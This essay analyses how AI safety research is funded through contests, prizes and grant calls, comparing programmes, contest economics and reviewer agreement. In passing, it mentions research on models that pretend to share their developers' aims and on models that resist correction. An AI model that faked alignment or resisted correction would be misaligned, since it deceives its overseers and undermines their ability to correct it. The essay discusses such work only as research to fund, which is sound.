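Gebauer used the ELK contest as a precedent for a contest on whole strategies, but the rule that made ELK work doesn't suit strategies. Under the Center's rule, a proposal loses if a breaker can describe any possible world in which it fails. One short strategy is for frontier companies to pause together, with an international agreement to follow. A breaker could imagine a company that announces a pause and keeps training in secret. If the planner adds inspectors, the breaker could imagine that the company bribes them. Every plan that depends on people will fail in some possible world, so either nobody would win or the prizes would go to plans that need almost no cooperation, which might well be worse than a joint pause.

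The organiser could instead accept only counterexamples with, say, at least a 10% chance of happening. But the judges would then have to agree on the chances. Open Philanthropy's judges disagreed widely about the risk of catastrophe, so a panel like theirs would probably also disagree about how likely a company is to cheat.

A flaw in a strategy may only lower its chance of success, whereas in the ELK contest one sound counterexample was enough to show that a method did not solve the problem. Suppose a plan's main measure has a 60% chance of working, and a reserve measure would work in half of the cases where the main one fails. The plan then has an 80% chance of success (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5). A critic who shows that the main measure has only a 30% chance has found a serious flaw, but the plan still has a 65% chance of success (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) and may still be the best one available.

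Short timelines make this difference more important. One ELK entrant wondered what the Center would do if it believed AGI was two years away and still had no method that survived every counterexample. It would presumably have to use the best flawed method it had. A company or government with two years left would be in the same position, and would find a ranking of imperfect plans more useful than a list of refutations.

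Some of the Center's practices would still be useful. An organiser could publish a list of standard objections, such as a rival only nine weeks behind, a stolen model, a government that refuses to act, or an AI that arrives three years later than expected. Entrants would have to answer each objection or explain why it could not arise. If a reader found a serious new objection during the contest, the organiser could add it to the list for later entrants. Judges would still have to assess the answers, but they could quickly set aside plans that ignored the obvious difficulties.

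The counterexample rule suits modules much better. An organiser could ask for a way of detecting secret training runs above a certain size, specify what the inspectors may see and how much the company can spend on hiding a run, and pay a second group to describe how they would evade detection. This would be close to the ELK contest, with a company in place of the reporter. A strategist would learn whether the detection method works, but not whether any company would agree to the inspections.

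The ELK contest, the AI Alignment Prize and the AI Alignment Awards have ended, and none of their organisers appears to have held another. The 2026 contests described earlier, such as Patel's and the Swift Centre's, ask for essays and policy briefs, which nobody could refute with a single counterexample. For technical problems, funders now seem to rely more on requests for proposals, which are submitted before there are any results to criticise.

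## Asking for research projects to fund

Some safety research costs too much for anyone to do in the hope of winning a prize. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford want to test, at a realistic scale, whether a new training method makes the results of training easier to predict. Both teams would have to pay for staff and computing before they had much to show a judge.

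Both have grants from the Alignment Project. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs this fund with companies, charities and other governments. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the plans of both, and of a team of economists who want to apply the theory of rules and incentives to controlling AI.

### From a list of topics to a final report

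A request for proposals starts with a list of topics, so that applicants know what the funder wants and reviewers have something to judge proposals against. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which advertises training placements with a large funder, says that drafting one section of such a request usually takes a long literature review and conversations with many outsiders. The Alignment Project's list comes down to how people can stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even when the systems try to, and how people can design systems that don't try.

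The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out the remaining steps:

1. *Expression of interest.* Applicants get 500 words for the problem and their solution, 500 for what they will deliver and when, and 200 for the budget. They also list their five most relevant earlier pieces of work.
2. *Screening.* Staff ask whether the project is relevant, feasible and innovative, whether anyone could act on its results, and whether the team is likely to deliver.
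3. *Full proposal.* Shortlisted applicants spend four weeks improving their plans with a "research sponsor" from the Institute's side.
4. *Review.* A panel that is independent of the sponsors assesses each proposal. Every funder in the coalition may also score it by its own criteria.
5. *Award.* The applicant signs an agreement within two weeks and starts work within another two. The Institute normally pays monthly in arrears, once the team has reported on its milestones.
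6. *Reporting.* The team submits a final report, and staff check it against what the team had agreed to produce.

A sponsor can point out a weakness in an idea while the applicant still has time to fix it, whereas judges in most contests see the idea only when it is too late to change. The manager of a small fund for research on corrigibility (roughly, an AI's willingness to let people correct it) found such early feedback useful even without formal sponsors. *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* (2026) reports that several winners had first sent in weaker proposals, received a discouraging reply and come back with much better ideas.

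Funders can also ask whether a project needs their money, though this is a weak safeguard because every applicant knows which answer the funder wants. The UK AI Security Institute did this for another of its programmes, the Challenge Fund, by seeking research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". Several winners of the AI Alignment Prize would not have met that condition.

### Three calls compared

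OpenAI announced its Superalignment Fast Grants on 14 December 2023, according to a post of the same name by Aschenbrenner (2023), one of the organisers. The company then had a "superalignment" team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered $10 million, in partnership with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and named three main topics: whether a strong model can learn the right lessons from a weaker supervisor, what happens inside models, and how AI can help people check the work of other AI systems. OpenAI welcomed researchers who had never worked on alignment.

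Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gave applicants far more guidance. Its *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research divides the field into 21 topics. It starred the eight it was most eager to support, such as experiments on models that only pretend to share their developers' aims. It marked three others with a dagger to warn applicants that it would set a high bar for proposals on those topics.

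| | Superalignment Fast Grants | Open Philanthropy's request | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | February 2024 | April 2025 | September 2025 |
| Topics | Three main ones, others welcome | 21, with favourites marked | Two broad questions |
| First application | Length not stated | 300 words | Up to 1,200 words in three parts |
| Total on offer | $10 million | About $40 million, or more for good applications | £15 million, later £27 million |
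| Size of grant | $100,000–$2 million, or $150,000 for a graduate student | $50,000–$5 million | £50,000–£1 million |
| Promised decision | 4 weeks after the deadline | 2 weeks for the first application, then about 2 months for the full one | 8–10 weeks after the deadline |
| Applications | More than 50 for each award | Not known | More than 800 |
| Projects funded | Not known | Not known separately | 60 |

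The figure for OpenAI, an acceptance rate below 2%, comes from University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024). The department won a grant, so it has some reason to make the award sound exclusive. The page appeared in November 2024, eight months after OpenAI had promised to reply, but the engineers may have known about the grant for much of that time.

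In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger credits the request with helping to raise the organisation's total spending on technical AI safety from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. The planned $40 million would account for a little over a third of that increase. The request may have contributed more, since the funder was willing to exceed its budget, but some of the growth would presumably have happened anyway.

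The Alignment Project funded about one applicant in 13. The Institute shortlisted only 101 of the 800 or more applications, then funded 60 of those. The high rejection rate at the first stage is the main argument for a short first application. In its request on AI governance, discussed below, Coefficient Giving estimated that an expression of interest takes up to an hour and a full proposal two to six hours. If 800 people each spent an hour on the first stage and 101 of them spent six more on a full proposal, the total would be about 1,400 hours. If all 800 wrote full proposals at six hours each, it would be 4,800, and most of the extra hours would go into proposals the funder would reject.

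### The calls of 2026

Coefficient Giving closed two requests early in 2026 that were closer to strategy than the technical one. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which covered six subjects, from law to international agreements, closed on 25 January. The funder wanted its staff to spend more time looking for important gaps themselves. It expected to give more money to AI governance in 2026, but fewer of those grants will start with an outside applicant's idea.

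The other request, for AI tools that improve forecasting and reasoning, closed on 7 February. Eighteen days later, the funder announced that it was winding down the fund behind the request. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* says that staff will still evaluate submissions but will probably support fewer projects than planned. Applicants lost less than the people who wrote essays for the Future Fund before FTX collapsed, since most had presumably written only a proposal, but they had no way of knowing that the funder was about to change its plans.

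Its later calls covered subjects related to AI safety. *Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity* invited expressions of interest of up to 500 words by 11 May for work on preventing and responding to engineered biological threats. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) advertised another $10–30 million for work on how transformative AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. That call stayed open until 21 August and excluded proposals to build new AI tools for health.

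When the British government announced the first Alignment Project grants in February, it expected to open a second round in the summer. But by August, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as "unlikely", though the Institute still expected to offer other academic grants.

OpenAI has moved from grants to a fellowship. It has dissolved its superalignment team, according to a New Yorker investigation summarised in The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*. Fellows receive a stipend, computing resources and advice from OpenAI's researchers between September 2026 and February 2027, and must produce something substantial by the end, such as a paper or a dataset. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, asked for more ambitious projects. Its *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* offered up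 to $1 million in one tier and $1 million to more than $5 million in the other, for projects lasting one to three years.

Smaller funders decide faster. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a summer 2026 overview of the field, reports that Manifund decides on some grants within days. Manifund does this by letting individual "regrantors" spend money on their own judgment, and it made 234 grants in 2025 with only about $6 million. A new fund, Lightcone Commons, planned four rounds a year, with two months between deadline and recommendations. Someone writing a short strategy paper mostly needs a few months' salary, and is probably better off applying to funders like these than waiting for a large call to reopen.

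### How long the first result takes

Open Philanthropy's request includes enough figures to estimate how much of a short timeline a research grant uses up. The funder supplied every number in the table below except the one month allowed for noticing the request and writing 300 words.

| Step | Months | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant notices the call and writes an expression of interest | 1 | 1 |
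| Funder replies | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Applicant writes a full proposal | 1.5 | 3 |
| Funder decides | 2 | 5 |
| Team does the research | 6–24 | 11–29 |

Someone who expects transformative AI in three years has 36 months. If each project takes five months on top of the research itself, a six-month project leaves 25 months to use the result, and a two-year project leaves seven. The difference is even bigger if one project has to build on another. A funder could complete three rounds of six-month projects in 33 months, learning something from each, or two rounds of one-year projects in 34 months, but only one round of two-year projects.

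Funders who worry about short timelines often promise quicker decisions, but shorter projects would save more time. If Open Philanthropy had halved both of its waiting times, applicants would have saved five weeks. Halving a two-year project saves a year, if the research can still produce something useful in the year that remains.

Real programmes also run late. The Alignment Project opened on 30 July 2025 and planned to tell applicants its decisions by 19 November. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) announced the awards on 20 February, three months after that date and nearly seven months after the launch, though some teams may have heard earlier. DIGIT reported that at the launch Geoffrey Irving, the Institute's chief scientist, had complained that progress on alignment was "not happening fast enough relative to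 the rapid pace of AI development".

The main texts of these calls mention AI timelines only as a reason for the research. OpenAI thought that superintelligence "could arrive within the next 10 years". Open Philanthropy wanted to prepare for the chance that AI could automate most knowledge work "in just a few years", but it expected projects to last from six months to two years. The governance request gives "the next 15 years" as an example of when AI could cause a catastrophe. The Alignment Project judges whether a team can finish "within the proposed timeline", meaning the team's own schedule.

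None of the requests includes a question about how much the applicant's work would be worth if transformative AI arrived within three years. The closest is the governance request's preference for people who make good decisions "under uncertainty and/or time constraints". This criterion applies to the applicant, not the project, so someone who meets it could still propose a project that finishes too late.

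It would also help if the form asked what applicants will have finished after six months and who could use it then. Teams with long projects could still answer well. For example, if Vladimir_Nesov is right that AI systems could continue half-finished theory, a team could promise to write up its unfinished ideas every six months, clearly enough for someone else, or an AI, to take over.

### Strategies that no team can carry out

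The Alignment Project's five criteria suit experiments, but most safety strategies would fail at least two of them. For example, the plan for a joint pause and then an international agreement isn't feasible within an applicant's budget, because no research team can make several rival companies stop. It would also fail the criterion that the team is likely to deliver, because no team has ever delivered anything similar.

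The applicant could get around this by asking for money to study the pause instead of bringing it about. The governance request listed "strategic analysis and threat modeling" among its six subjects, and offered funding to flesh out policies, compare them with past attempts to manage dangerous technologies, or explain why a policy would not work. A researcher could have applied to study how companies would check on one another during a pause, or under what conditions a government would agree to one.

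Even so, the request would mostly have produced modules. It preferred experienced researchers at established institutions, and projects with a narrow scope, a particular audience and a clear idea of which related questions to leave out. These are sensible ways to avoid paying for vague work, but a whole strategy has a very wide scope and several audiences, and whether it works often depends on those related questions. If a funder supports one team on inspections, another on treaty law and a third on company policy, the three reports may be good individually but assume different arrival dates for transformative AI.

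Somebody then has to combine the pieces, and Coefficient Giving seems to see this as a job for its own staff. Berger admits that the organisation has no single theory of how to make AI go well. He also thinks there is a large gap between a good theoretical paper on using AI systems for safety research and a plan for spending money on it, and he is considering rebuilding an internal research team to close that gap. After noticing that people with short timelines had made much better predictions than he had, he put a colleague, Claire Zabel, in charge of preparing for short timelines, rather than announcing a call for strategies. She is hiring a team and sorting through possible projects.

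This may well be quicker than a public call, and a small team can keep its assumptions consistent. But it also makes the strategy of the field's largest funder hard for outsiders to criticise. Hobbhahn had the same worry about AI companies that might have unpublished plans.

### Who should choose the topics?

Coefficient Giving is unusually frank in calling its list "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". It considered proposals on other subjects, but gave priority to those on the list. A researcher who needs a salary will therefore look for the starred topic nearest to their own interests, and the funder may later take the large number of proposals on that topic as a sign that it chose well. The bias matters more because Coefficient Giving provides so much of the money. By the bulletin's rough estimates, it gave about $400 million of the roughly $550 million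 that came from the main AI safety funders in 2025.

Applicants also adapt to a funder's opinions. The manager of the corrigibility fund worried that publishing those opinions would help people imitate them, and grew suspicious of applicants who cited the manager's work without seeming to understand it. Berger sees a similar danger on the funder's side, and wants to avoid "thinking we have all the answers" and treating researchers like subcontractors.

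Funders who leave the subject open can struggle to evaluate the proposals they receive. In 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander invited applications for a wide range of projects and funded 42 of the 654 he received, according to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025). He turned down some good ideas partly because he could not evaluate them in enough depth to feel comfortable funding them. Evaluating a broad range of proposals also takes many people. For one call that drew just over 300 applications, the UK AI Security Institute and its partners used more than 150 outside reviewers to choose a shortlist of 82, of which they funded 20. FAR.AI, a research organisation that also makes grants, stopped taking open applications for a time because it had too few evaluators. Its *Grantmaking* page explains that it would consider only people whom trusted experts had nominated. This restriction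 probably narrows the range of ideas more than any list of topics would.

It is harder to show that open calls attract vaguer proposals. Alexander funded about 6% of his applicants and the Alignment Project 7 or 8%, but those rates depend on each funder's budget as well as the quality of the proposals. The corrigibility fund is more informative because applicants could approach its one subject however they liked. More than 100 people applied, and many of their proposals were similar. A lot of applicants wanted to show that today's models sometimes resist correction, which the fund's manager thought was easy and not very interesting. Almost nobody proposed philosophical work, mathematical definitions, or research on how training an AI to be corrigible might affect the AI's welfare.

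This weakens the case against topic lists, since applicants who choose their own topics may all choose the same one. The Alignment Research Center had much the same experience with its ELK contest. When the corrigibility fund opened its second round, the manager named the three neglected approaches. A list like this also steers applicants, but towards what others have left out, and a funder can update it after every round.

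The bias is more serious for strategy than for experiments. If a funder wrongly believes that a method of monitoring AI works and pays people to test it, the results may correct the mistake. A strategy produces no such results until someone carries it out. Open Philanthropy put two of its three daggers on the topics most likely to show that its list was wrong. One marked conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI and "what needs to be done to avoid them". The other marked entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, in case none of the existing ones is good enough. This is defensible because such work is very hard to judge and the funder had a separate request for governance, though that request has now closed.

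A funder could keep its list but set aside a tenth of the money for proposals that argue the list is wrong, and choose reviewers who didn't help write the list. For the 2025 request, that tenth would have been $4 million, about 18 times what Open Philanthropy paid the winners of its contest for essays challenging its views on AI.

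## How prizes differ from grants, and how many entrants and winners to have

A funder that has $100,000 and wants a safety strategy within a year could give four people $25,000 each to write one, or offer the whole sum as a prize for the best strategy anyone sends in. With grants, the funder loses its money if the four have nothing useful to say, whereas with a prize the entrants bear that risk.

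Before giving a grant, a funder must judge who is likely to write a good plan. It can award a prize without knowing anything about the entrants, as long as it can recognise a good answer. Patel could therefore use his *Blog prize for the big questions about AI* to look for a colleague among strangers.

*Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2008) studies companies that invite outsiders to solve their research problems. Terwiesch and Xu think contests suit only problems that the company can describe clearly, not highly complex ones whose parts interact in ill-defined ways. A whole safety strategy looks very much like one of these complex problems.

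People can also go on disagreeing about a strategy after someone has written it. A funder who offers a prize therefore still has to make a difficult judgment, but makes it after reading a finished plan, which reveals more than a CV and a 500-word proposal. But the entrants bear an extra risk, because a good plan may lose if the judges reject its premises.

### Why more entries can help

When nobody knows which approach is right, a contest lets many people try different ones at once. Suppose that the quality of entries follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that each entry is an independent draw from it. The average entry doesn't improve as more people enter, but the best one does. Measured in standard deviations above the average, the expected quality of the best of n entries is

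E(n) = ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

where φ(x) is the density of the bell curve at quality x and Φ(x) is the chance that a single entry falls below x. Any of the n entries could be the best, and the other n − 1 must then all be worse. The answer is about 1.5 for 10 entries, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. The first 90 extra entries therefore add one standard deviation, and the next 900 add only 0.7, although judges have ten times as much to read.

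This helps an organiser who cares only about the best entry. Terwiesch and Xu point out that a research department would rather have one outstanding idea and 100 bad ones than 101 good ones, and the same is true of a company looking for a single plan to follow. But an organiser who wants to assemble a strategy from many modules also needs the ordinary entries to be good.

The calculation assumes that the judges can pick out the best entry and that the extra entrants are as able as the first ones. However, extra entrants can still help if they are less able. If ten experts enter, their best entry should be about 1.5 standard deviations above the experts' average. If 90 newcomers enter whose work is one standard deviation worse on average but equally varied, their best entry should be almost exactly as good (2.47 − 1 = 1.47). An open contest can therefore find excellent work among mostly mediocre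 entries, if someone reads them all carefully.

The independence of the entries matters much more. If 100 people send in only ten different ideas, the organiser has ten draws. Even partial overlap has a large effect. If half of the variance in quality comes from something all the entrants share, such as a reading list or a mistaken assumption, the expected best of 100 entries is √0.5 × 2.51, or about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. Sixteen independent entries would do as well.

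The entrants in the ELK contest and the applicants to the corrigibility fund produced many similar ideas. A conditional prompt probably makes ideas even more similar, because everyone starts from the same premise. An organiser might therefore gain more by approaching diplomats, engineers and lawyers separately than by doubling the number of entrants from one forum. Terwiesch and Xu cite a study of 166 scientific problems on InnoCentive, a website that runs contests for companies. It found that success was related to attracting specialists with diverse interests.

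### Why each entrant may try less hard

More rivals also give each entrant less reason to work. Some economists had concluded from this that a research contest should admit as few as two competitors. Terwiesch and Xu put both effects into one model. In their version for open-ended ideas, all entrants are equally able, and the quality of an entry depends on the effort behind it and on how well it happens to suit the organiser's taste. For a given prize, each entrant's effort is proportional to

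(n − 1) / n².

| Entrants | Expected best of n normal draws | Effort by each entrant, compared with a contest of two |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 100% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 36% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.4% |

With n entrants, total effort is proportional to (n − 1) / n, so a thousand entrants together do less than twice as much work as two, and each does much less.

The model assumes that the first hours of work improve an entry the most, so quality falls more slowly than effort. In a large contest, the expected quality of the best entry changes with the number of entrants by roughly

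(μ − θ) × ln n,

where μ measures how widely entries vary by chance and θ measures how much effort improves them. (Chance here follows a slightly different curve from the normal one, with a longer upper tail.) Adding entrants helps if μ is larger than θ. In this model it has to be, because otherwise the entrants would compete so hard that their work cost them more than they could expect to win, and they would stay away. Terwiesch and Xu conclude that an organiser who cares only about the best idea should let everyone in. If the organiser cares about the average entry instead, the μ term disappears and each additional entrant does harm.

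Entrants in the model also work less when μ is high, because effort then has less influence on who wins. If entrants in a strategy contest think the result will depend mainly on whether the judges happen to share their view of China or of timelines, they have little reason to spend another week checking their plan.

### A test on 9,661 software contests

*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) measured both effects in programming contests held regularly by the company TopCoder. Programmers had 75 minutes to solve three problems, and a computer scored their solutions for correctness and speed. TopCoder divided the entrants into virtual rooms of at most 20 people. Everyone worked on the same problems but competed mainly with the others in their room.

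The rooms differed slightly in size, partly because some people signed up and didn't appear. They didn't know the problems or their rivals beforehand, so the differences were close to random. Boudreau and colleagues could therefore compare results on the same problem across rooms of different sizes, after adjusting for the programmers' past ratings. Their data covered 9,661 contests on 645 problems, held between 2001 and 2007, and nearly all had between 15 and 20 competitors.

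The study measured a problem's uncertainty by the number of fields it drew on. One problem asked how far a stack of playing cards could reach over the edge of a table, which a programmer can work out from a well-known mathematical series. Of the 264 solutions submitted, 82% were correct. Another problem, about passing and scoring in basketball, combined geometry, probability and the mathematics of networks, and had no standard method. Only 47 of the 338 people who opened it solved it.

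| Effect of one more competitor, in points | Average score in the room | Top score in the room |
|---|---|---|
| All problems | −4.63 | −0.88 (could be zero) |
| Problems in one field | −8.07 | −5.46 |
| Problems in several fields | −2.32 | +2.19 |

The average score was about 283 points and the average top score about 314. Adding a competitor made the typical entry worse, as the theory predicts, but left the best one almost unchanged overall, because the extra attempt made up for competitors' reduced effort. The effect on the top score varied by problem, and going from 15 competitors to 20 would lower it by about 27 points for a problem in one field but raise it by about 11 for a problem in several. Boudreau and colleagues recommend unrestricted entry only when the problem is highly uncertain.

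The difference between the two kinds of problem is unlikely to be due to chance. The gain of 2.19 points is less certain and, given the published margins of error, could easily be zero. The researchers also found that the average score fell by about as much in contests that offered no money. Programmers cared about their public ratings, so a contest for strategies probably could not avoid the effect by offering prestige instead of money.

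A safety strategy draws on engineering, law and diplomacy and has no standard method, so the study gives some support to open entry. But its contestants programmed for 75 minutes, while a strategy takes several weeks to plan. Programmers discouraged by the number of rivals had already turned up, whereas strategists who expect hundreds of rivals may never start. The study also provides no evidence on what happens when the number of entrants rises from 20 to 600. And TopCoder's computer identified the top score without error, while a panel of judges may miss the best entry and so lose the benefit of a larger contest.

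### One large prize or many small ones

In 1902 the statistician Francis Galton asked how the organiser of a competition should divide £100 between a first and a second prize, and recommended a ratio of three to one. Moldovanu and Sela (2001) studied the problem again in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, using a model in which contestants differ in ability, each knows only their own ability, and whoever makes the greatest effort wins.

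Adding a second prize makes the ablest contestants work less hard, because they lose less by missing first place, but it makes those of middling ability work harder, because they now have a prize within reach. Moldovanu and Sela found that the loss outweighs the gain if each additional hour of work is no harder for a contestant than the last, so the organiser should put all the money into one prize. If each additional hour is harder than the last, as is probably usual for people who write their entries in the evenings after a full-time job, several prizes may be better. A later paper, *Effort-Maximizing Contests*, finds that in some cases of this kind the organiser of a large contest should give a prize to nearly everyone.

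However, Moldovanu and Sela assume that the organiser wants the greatest total effort, whereas someone looking for a strategy mostly wants the best entry. For open-ended ideas, Terwiesch and Xu find that one prize is better than two of the same total value, but they assume that entrants don't mind risk. Most people would rather have a good chance of $5,000 than a slim chance of $50,000, so offering only one large prize may deter them from entering.

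Gebauer's proposal was a compromise, with one large first prize and many honourable mentions of $500. His largest contest would have had 20 honourable mentions, so each of 100 equally able entrants would have had a one-in-five chance of getting one, worth $100 on average, which wouldn't make anyone work much harder. He wanted the small prizes to persuade people to enter. Moldovanu and Sela's model can't be used to test whether they would, because it fixes the number of contestants in advance. Recognition alone might have persuaded people just as well.

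Earlier contests also suggest that money has a limited influence on how many people enter:

| Contest | Entries | Prize money | Prize money per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's blog prize, 2026 | More than 600 | $20,000 | Less than $34 |
| AI Alignment Awards, 2022–23 | 118 | $61,000 | About $520 |
| ELK, 2022 | 197 | $274,000 | About $1,390 |
| Open Philanthropy's worldview contest, 2023 | 135 | $225,000 | About $1,670 |

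Patel paid the least and attracted the most entries, but he also had a large audience, asked for only 1,000 words and might have hired the winner. Larger prizes may therefore still help. The table suggests that an organiser who wants more entries should first consider asking for shorter ones.

### A billion dollars for alignment

Some people have proposed prizes thousands of times larger. Karnofsky asked what result in AI alignment would deserve a $1 billion prize. He thought funders would be excited to offer a well-designed one, but expected that defining the goal, guiding entrants and judging entries would take a lot of work. He wanted somebody to first do the hard thinking about what was worth rewarding.

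Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, studied the idea in autumn 2022, before the collapse of FTX. The study's author spent about 16 hours on it and warned readers to expect mistakes. The study started from the Millennium Prizes, which offer $1 million for each of seven famous mathematical problems. At a rough guess, people had spent seven million hours on those problems in about 20 years. If an alignment prize attracted a fortieth of that, it would produce 175,000 hours of research, about 6% of all the time the author thought people had ever spent on AI safety.

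At $1 billion, this comes to about $5,700 an hour. A $100 million prize that attracted the same people would cost a tenth as much. The sponsor pays only if somebody wins, though the author thought an unclaimed prize might damage the reputation of the whole field. The author later doubted the comparison, because mathematicians value the Millennium Prizes largely for their prestige, which a new prize could not easily match. Someone consulted for the study thought several $10 million contests would be better than one $100 million contest, since theorists, machine-learning researchers, mathematicians and philosophers would each respond to a different question.

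Rethink Priorities concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a suitable question, one that was difficult, important and open to outsiders, and that a solver could clearly show they had solved. A stranger would not be persuaded to spend years on a problem if the test of success were "these five alignment researchers liked it". The Future Fund had suggested several goals for prizes, such as working out everything that happens inside an image-recognition network of a certain size. These goals are relatively easy to check, but they are all technical, and meeting them would not show a company or government what to do.

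### Paying for outcomes

In 2026, an entrant in Manifund's essay prize revived the idea for a different reason. The entrant argued that AI safety might soon receive more money than its grantmakers could spend well, particularly if Anthropic sold shares to the public and its founders gave away most of their wealth. At Coefficient Giving, three people evaluated more than $140 million of technical grants in 2025, about $46 million each. Hiring more grantmakers would help, but funders would still need more staff whenever they had more money. The entrant therefore recommended that funders describe the outcomes they want and pay whoever achieves them.

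It proposed a prize of at least $100 million for a difficult and easily recognised goal, and smaller rewards of $50,000 to $500,000 for specific results, such as repeating an important experiment. It also proposed an advance market commitment, a promise to help pay for a product that doesn't exist yet. In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation set aside $1.5 billion to top up the price of pneumococcal vaccines for poorer countries, and any manufacturer that met preset standards could qualify. Pannu's plan to guarantee purchases of germ-killing lamps works similarly. For AI safety, donors might top up the price of a tool for auditing AI systems if it met a published specification.

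This would probably work for auditing tools, but writing the specification would still take expert judgment. The essay leaves open the goal of its $100 million prize, and Rethink Priorities and Karnofsky had both considered choosing the goal the hard part.

The essay also emphasized the Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight, for which teams spent more than $100 million in pursuit of $10 million. This was a bargain for the sponsor, but the losing teams and their backers paid for it. An AI safety funder should be less pleased with such a ratio, because if the entrants would otherwise be doing safety research, the time they waste is a loss to the funder's own cause.

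Paying by outcome is particularly awkward for a strategy. The outcome that matters is avoiding catastrophe, but nobody can observe that in time to pay for it, and the world might have avoided catastrophe without the strategy. A sponsor would have to reward an earlier sign of success and could easily choose one that people can fake. Suppose it offered $50 million to whoever persuaded three leading AI companies to sign an agreement to pause. The easiest way to win would be to write an agreement with so many exceptions that no company had to pause. *AI safety prizes*, a list of the advantages and drawbacks of such schemes, warns of this danger and recommends specifying very carefully what the sponsor wants. A panel of experts could reject such an agreement, but entrants would then try to guess what the panel likes.

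Prizes also discourage people from sharing unfinished work. If someone discovers in the first week of a four-month contest that a company's plan depends on a false assumption, they have a good reason to keep it from rivals until the deadline. Gebauer's offer to accept recently published work would have reduced this incentive, and small rewards paid as results arrive would probably reduce it more.

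Experienced researchers may not enter prize contests. Someone who gives up two months for a 10% chance of $50,000 would earn $5,000 on average and most likely nothing, whereas a grant would pay for those two months with certainty. A colleague of the author at Rethink Priorities suspected that the people most attracted by prize money might not be the best researchers, because established computer scientists already earn well and would have to interrupt their own work. The study therefore mentions that very high salaries for alignment researchers might be a better use of the money.

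A two-round contest would keep some of the advantages of both prizes and grants. Terwiesch and Xu suggest a large first round that demands little work, followed by a small second round in which each remaining contestant has a good chance of winning. For a safety strategy, 100 people might each send a one-page outline. The organiser could choose ten finalists for the promise and variety of their outlines, pay each $5,000 to write a full plan, and award $25,000 to the best, for a total of $75,000. By Terwiesch and Xu's formula, each finalist would work about nine times as hard for the final prize as they would against 99 rivals. Experienced people would also know after a day's work whether they would be paid for the rest.

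## How entries are judged, and how the exercise itself is evaluated

The organisers of such a two-round contest have to pick ten outlines out of 100, then one plan out of ten. Afterwards they have to decide whether the contest was worth $75,000. This is a separate judgment, though organisers often merge the two when they announce results. A good winner doesn't prove that the contest was worthwhile, because the contest added little if the winner would have published the same plan anyway. And a contest whose judges chose the wrong winner may still be worthwhile if an official reads the entry that came 14th.

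### Criteria that pick different winners

Judges usually look for some mix of four qualities in a strategy. An entry is *novel* if it differs from what the judges have already read, *concrete* if it specifies who does what, when and at what cost, and *feasible* if those people could do it and probably would. Judges may also consider how much an entry *changed their views*.

Suppose three entries reach the final of the imaginary foundation's contest on what the US government should do about a superhuman AI researcher. In entry A, federal inspectors move into the company within a week, under powers the government already has, and the author lists the staff and costs. In entry B, the government rents all the computing capacity of the company's rivals for six months so that nobody can race to catch up. The author of entry C argues that officials would hear about the AI only months after the company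 trained it, so most plans start too late, and recommends little except faster reporting. One judge gives these marks out of ten:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 2 | 9 | 5 |
| Concreteness | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Feasibility | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Effect on the judge's views | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Total | **22** | 21 | 21 |
| Total if novelty counts double | 24 | **30** | 26 |
| Total if effect on views counts double | 24 | 26 | **30** |

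The weight the organiser gives each criterion can change which entry wins, even if the judges' opinions of the entries stay the same. Novelty and feasibility conflict especially often, because people are surest that a step is feasible when somebody has already taken it. Publishing the weights tells entrants what to aim for, though judges may still disagree about the marks.

### How far judges agree

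The best evidence on whether reviewers agree comes from research grants. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. They had 43 reviewers assess the same group of 25 applications, and found no agreement about quality in either the scores or the written comments. Reviewers who listed similar numbers of strengths and weaknesses also gave different scores. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on what it proposed.

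According to *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018), the NIH had funded all the applications in the study, some at once and the others after revision. This made the study a hard test. Reviewers who can't rank good proposals may still be able to recognise bad ones.

Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, studied 72 biomedical applications, each scored by three reviewers. They calculated the reliability of a single score, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications. It was 0.37 or 0.43 across all 72, depending on the method, but much lower, and in several cases exactly zero, when they kept only the highest-rated applications. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found a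 similar pattern. Pairs of reviewers agreed 81–82% of the time on whether a weaker application deserved funding, but only 33–35% of the time for the top ones.

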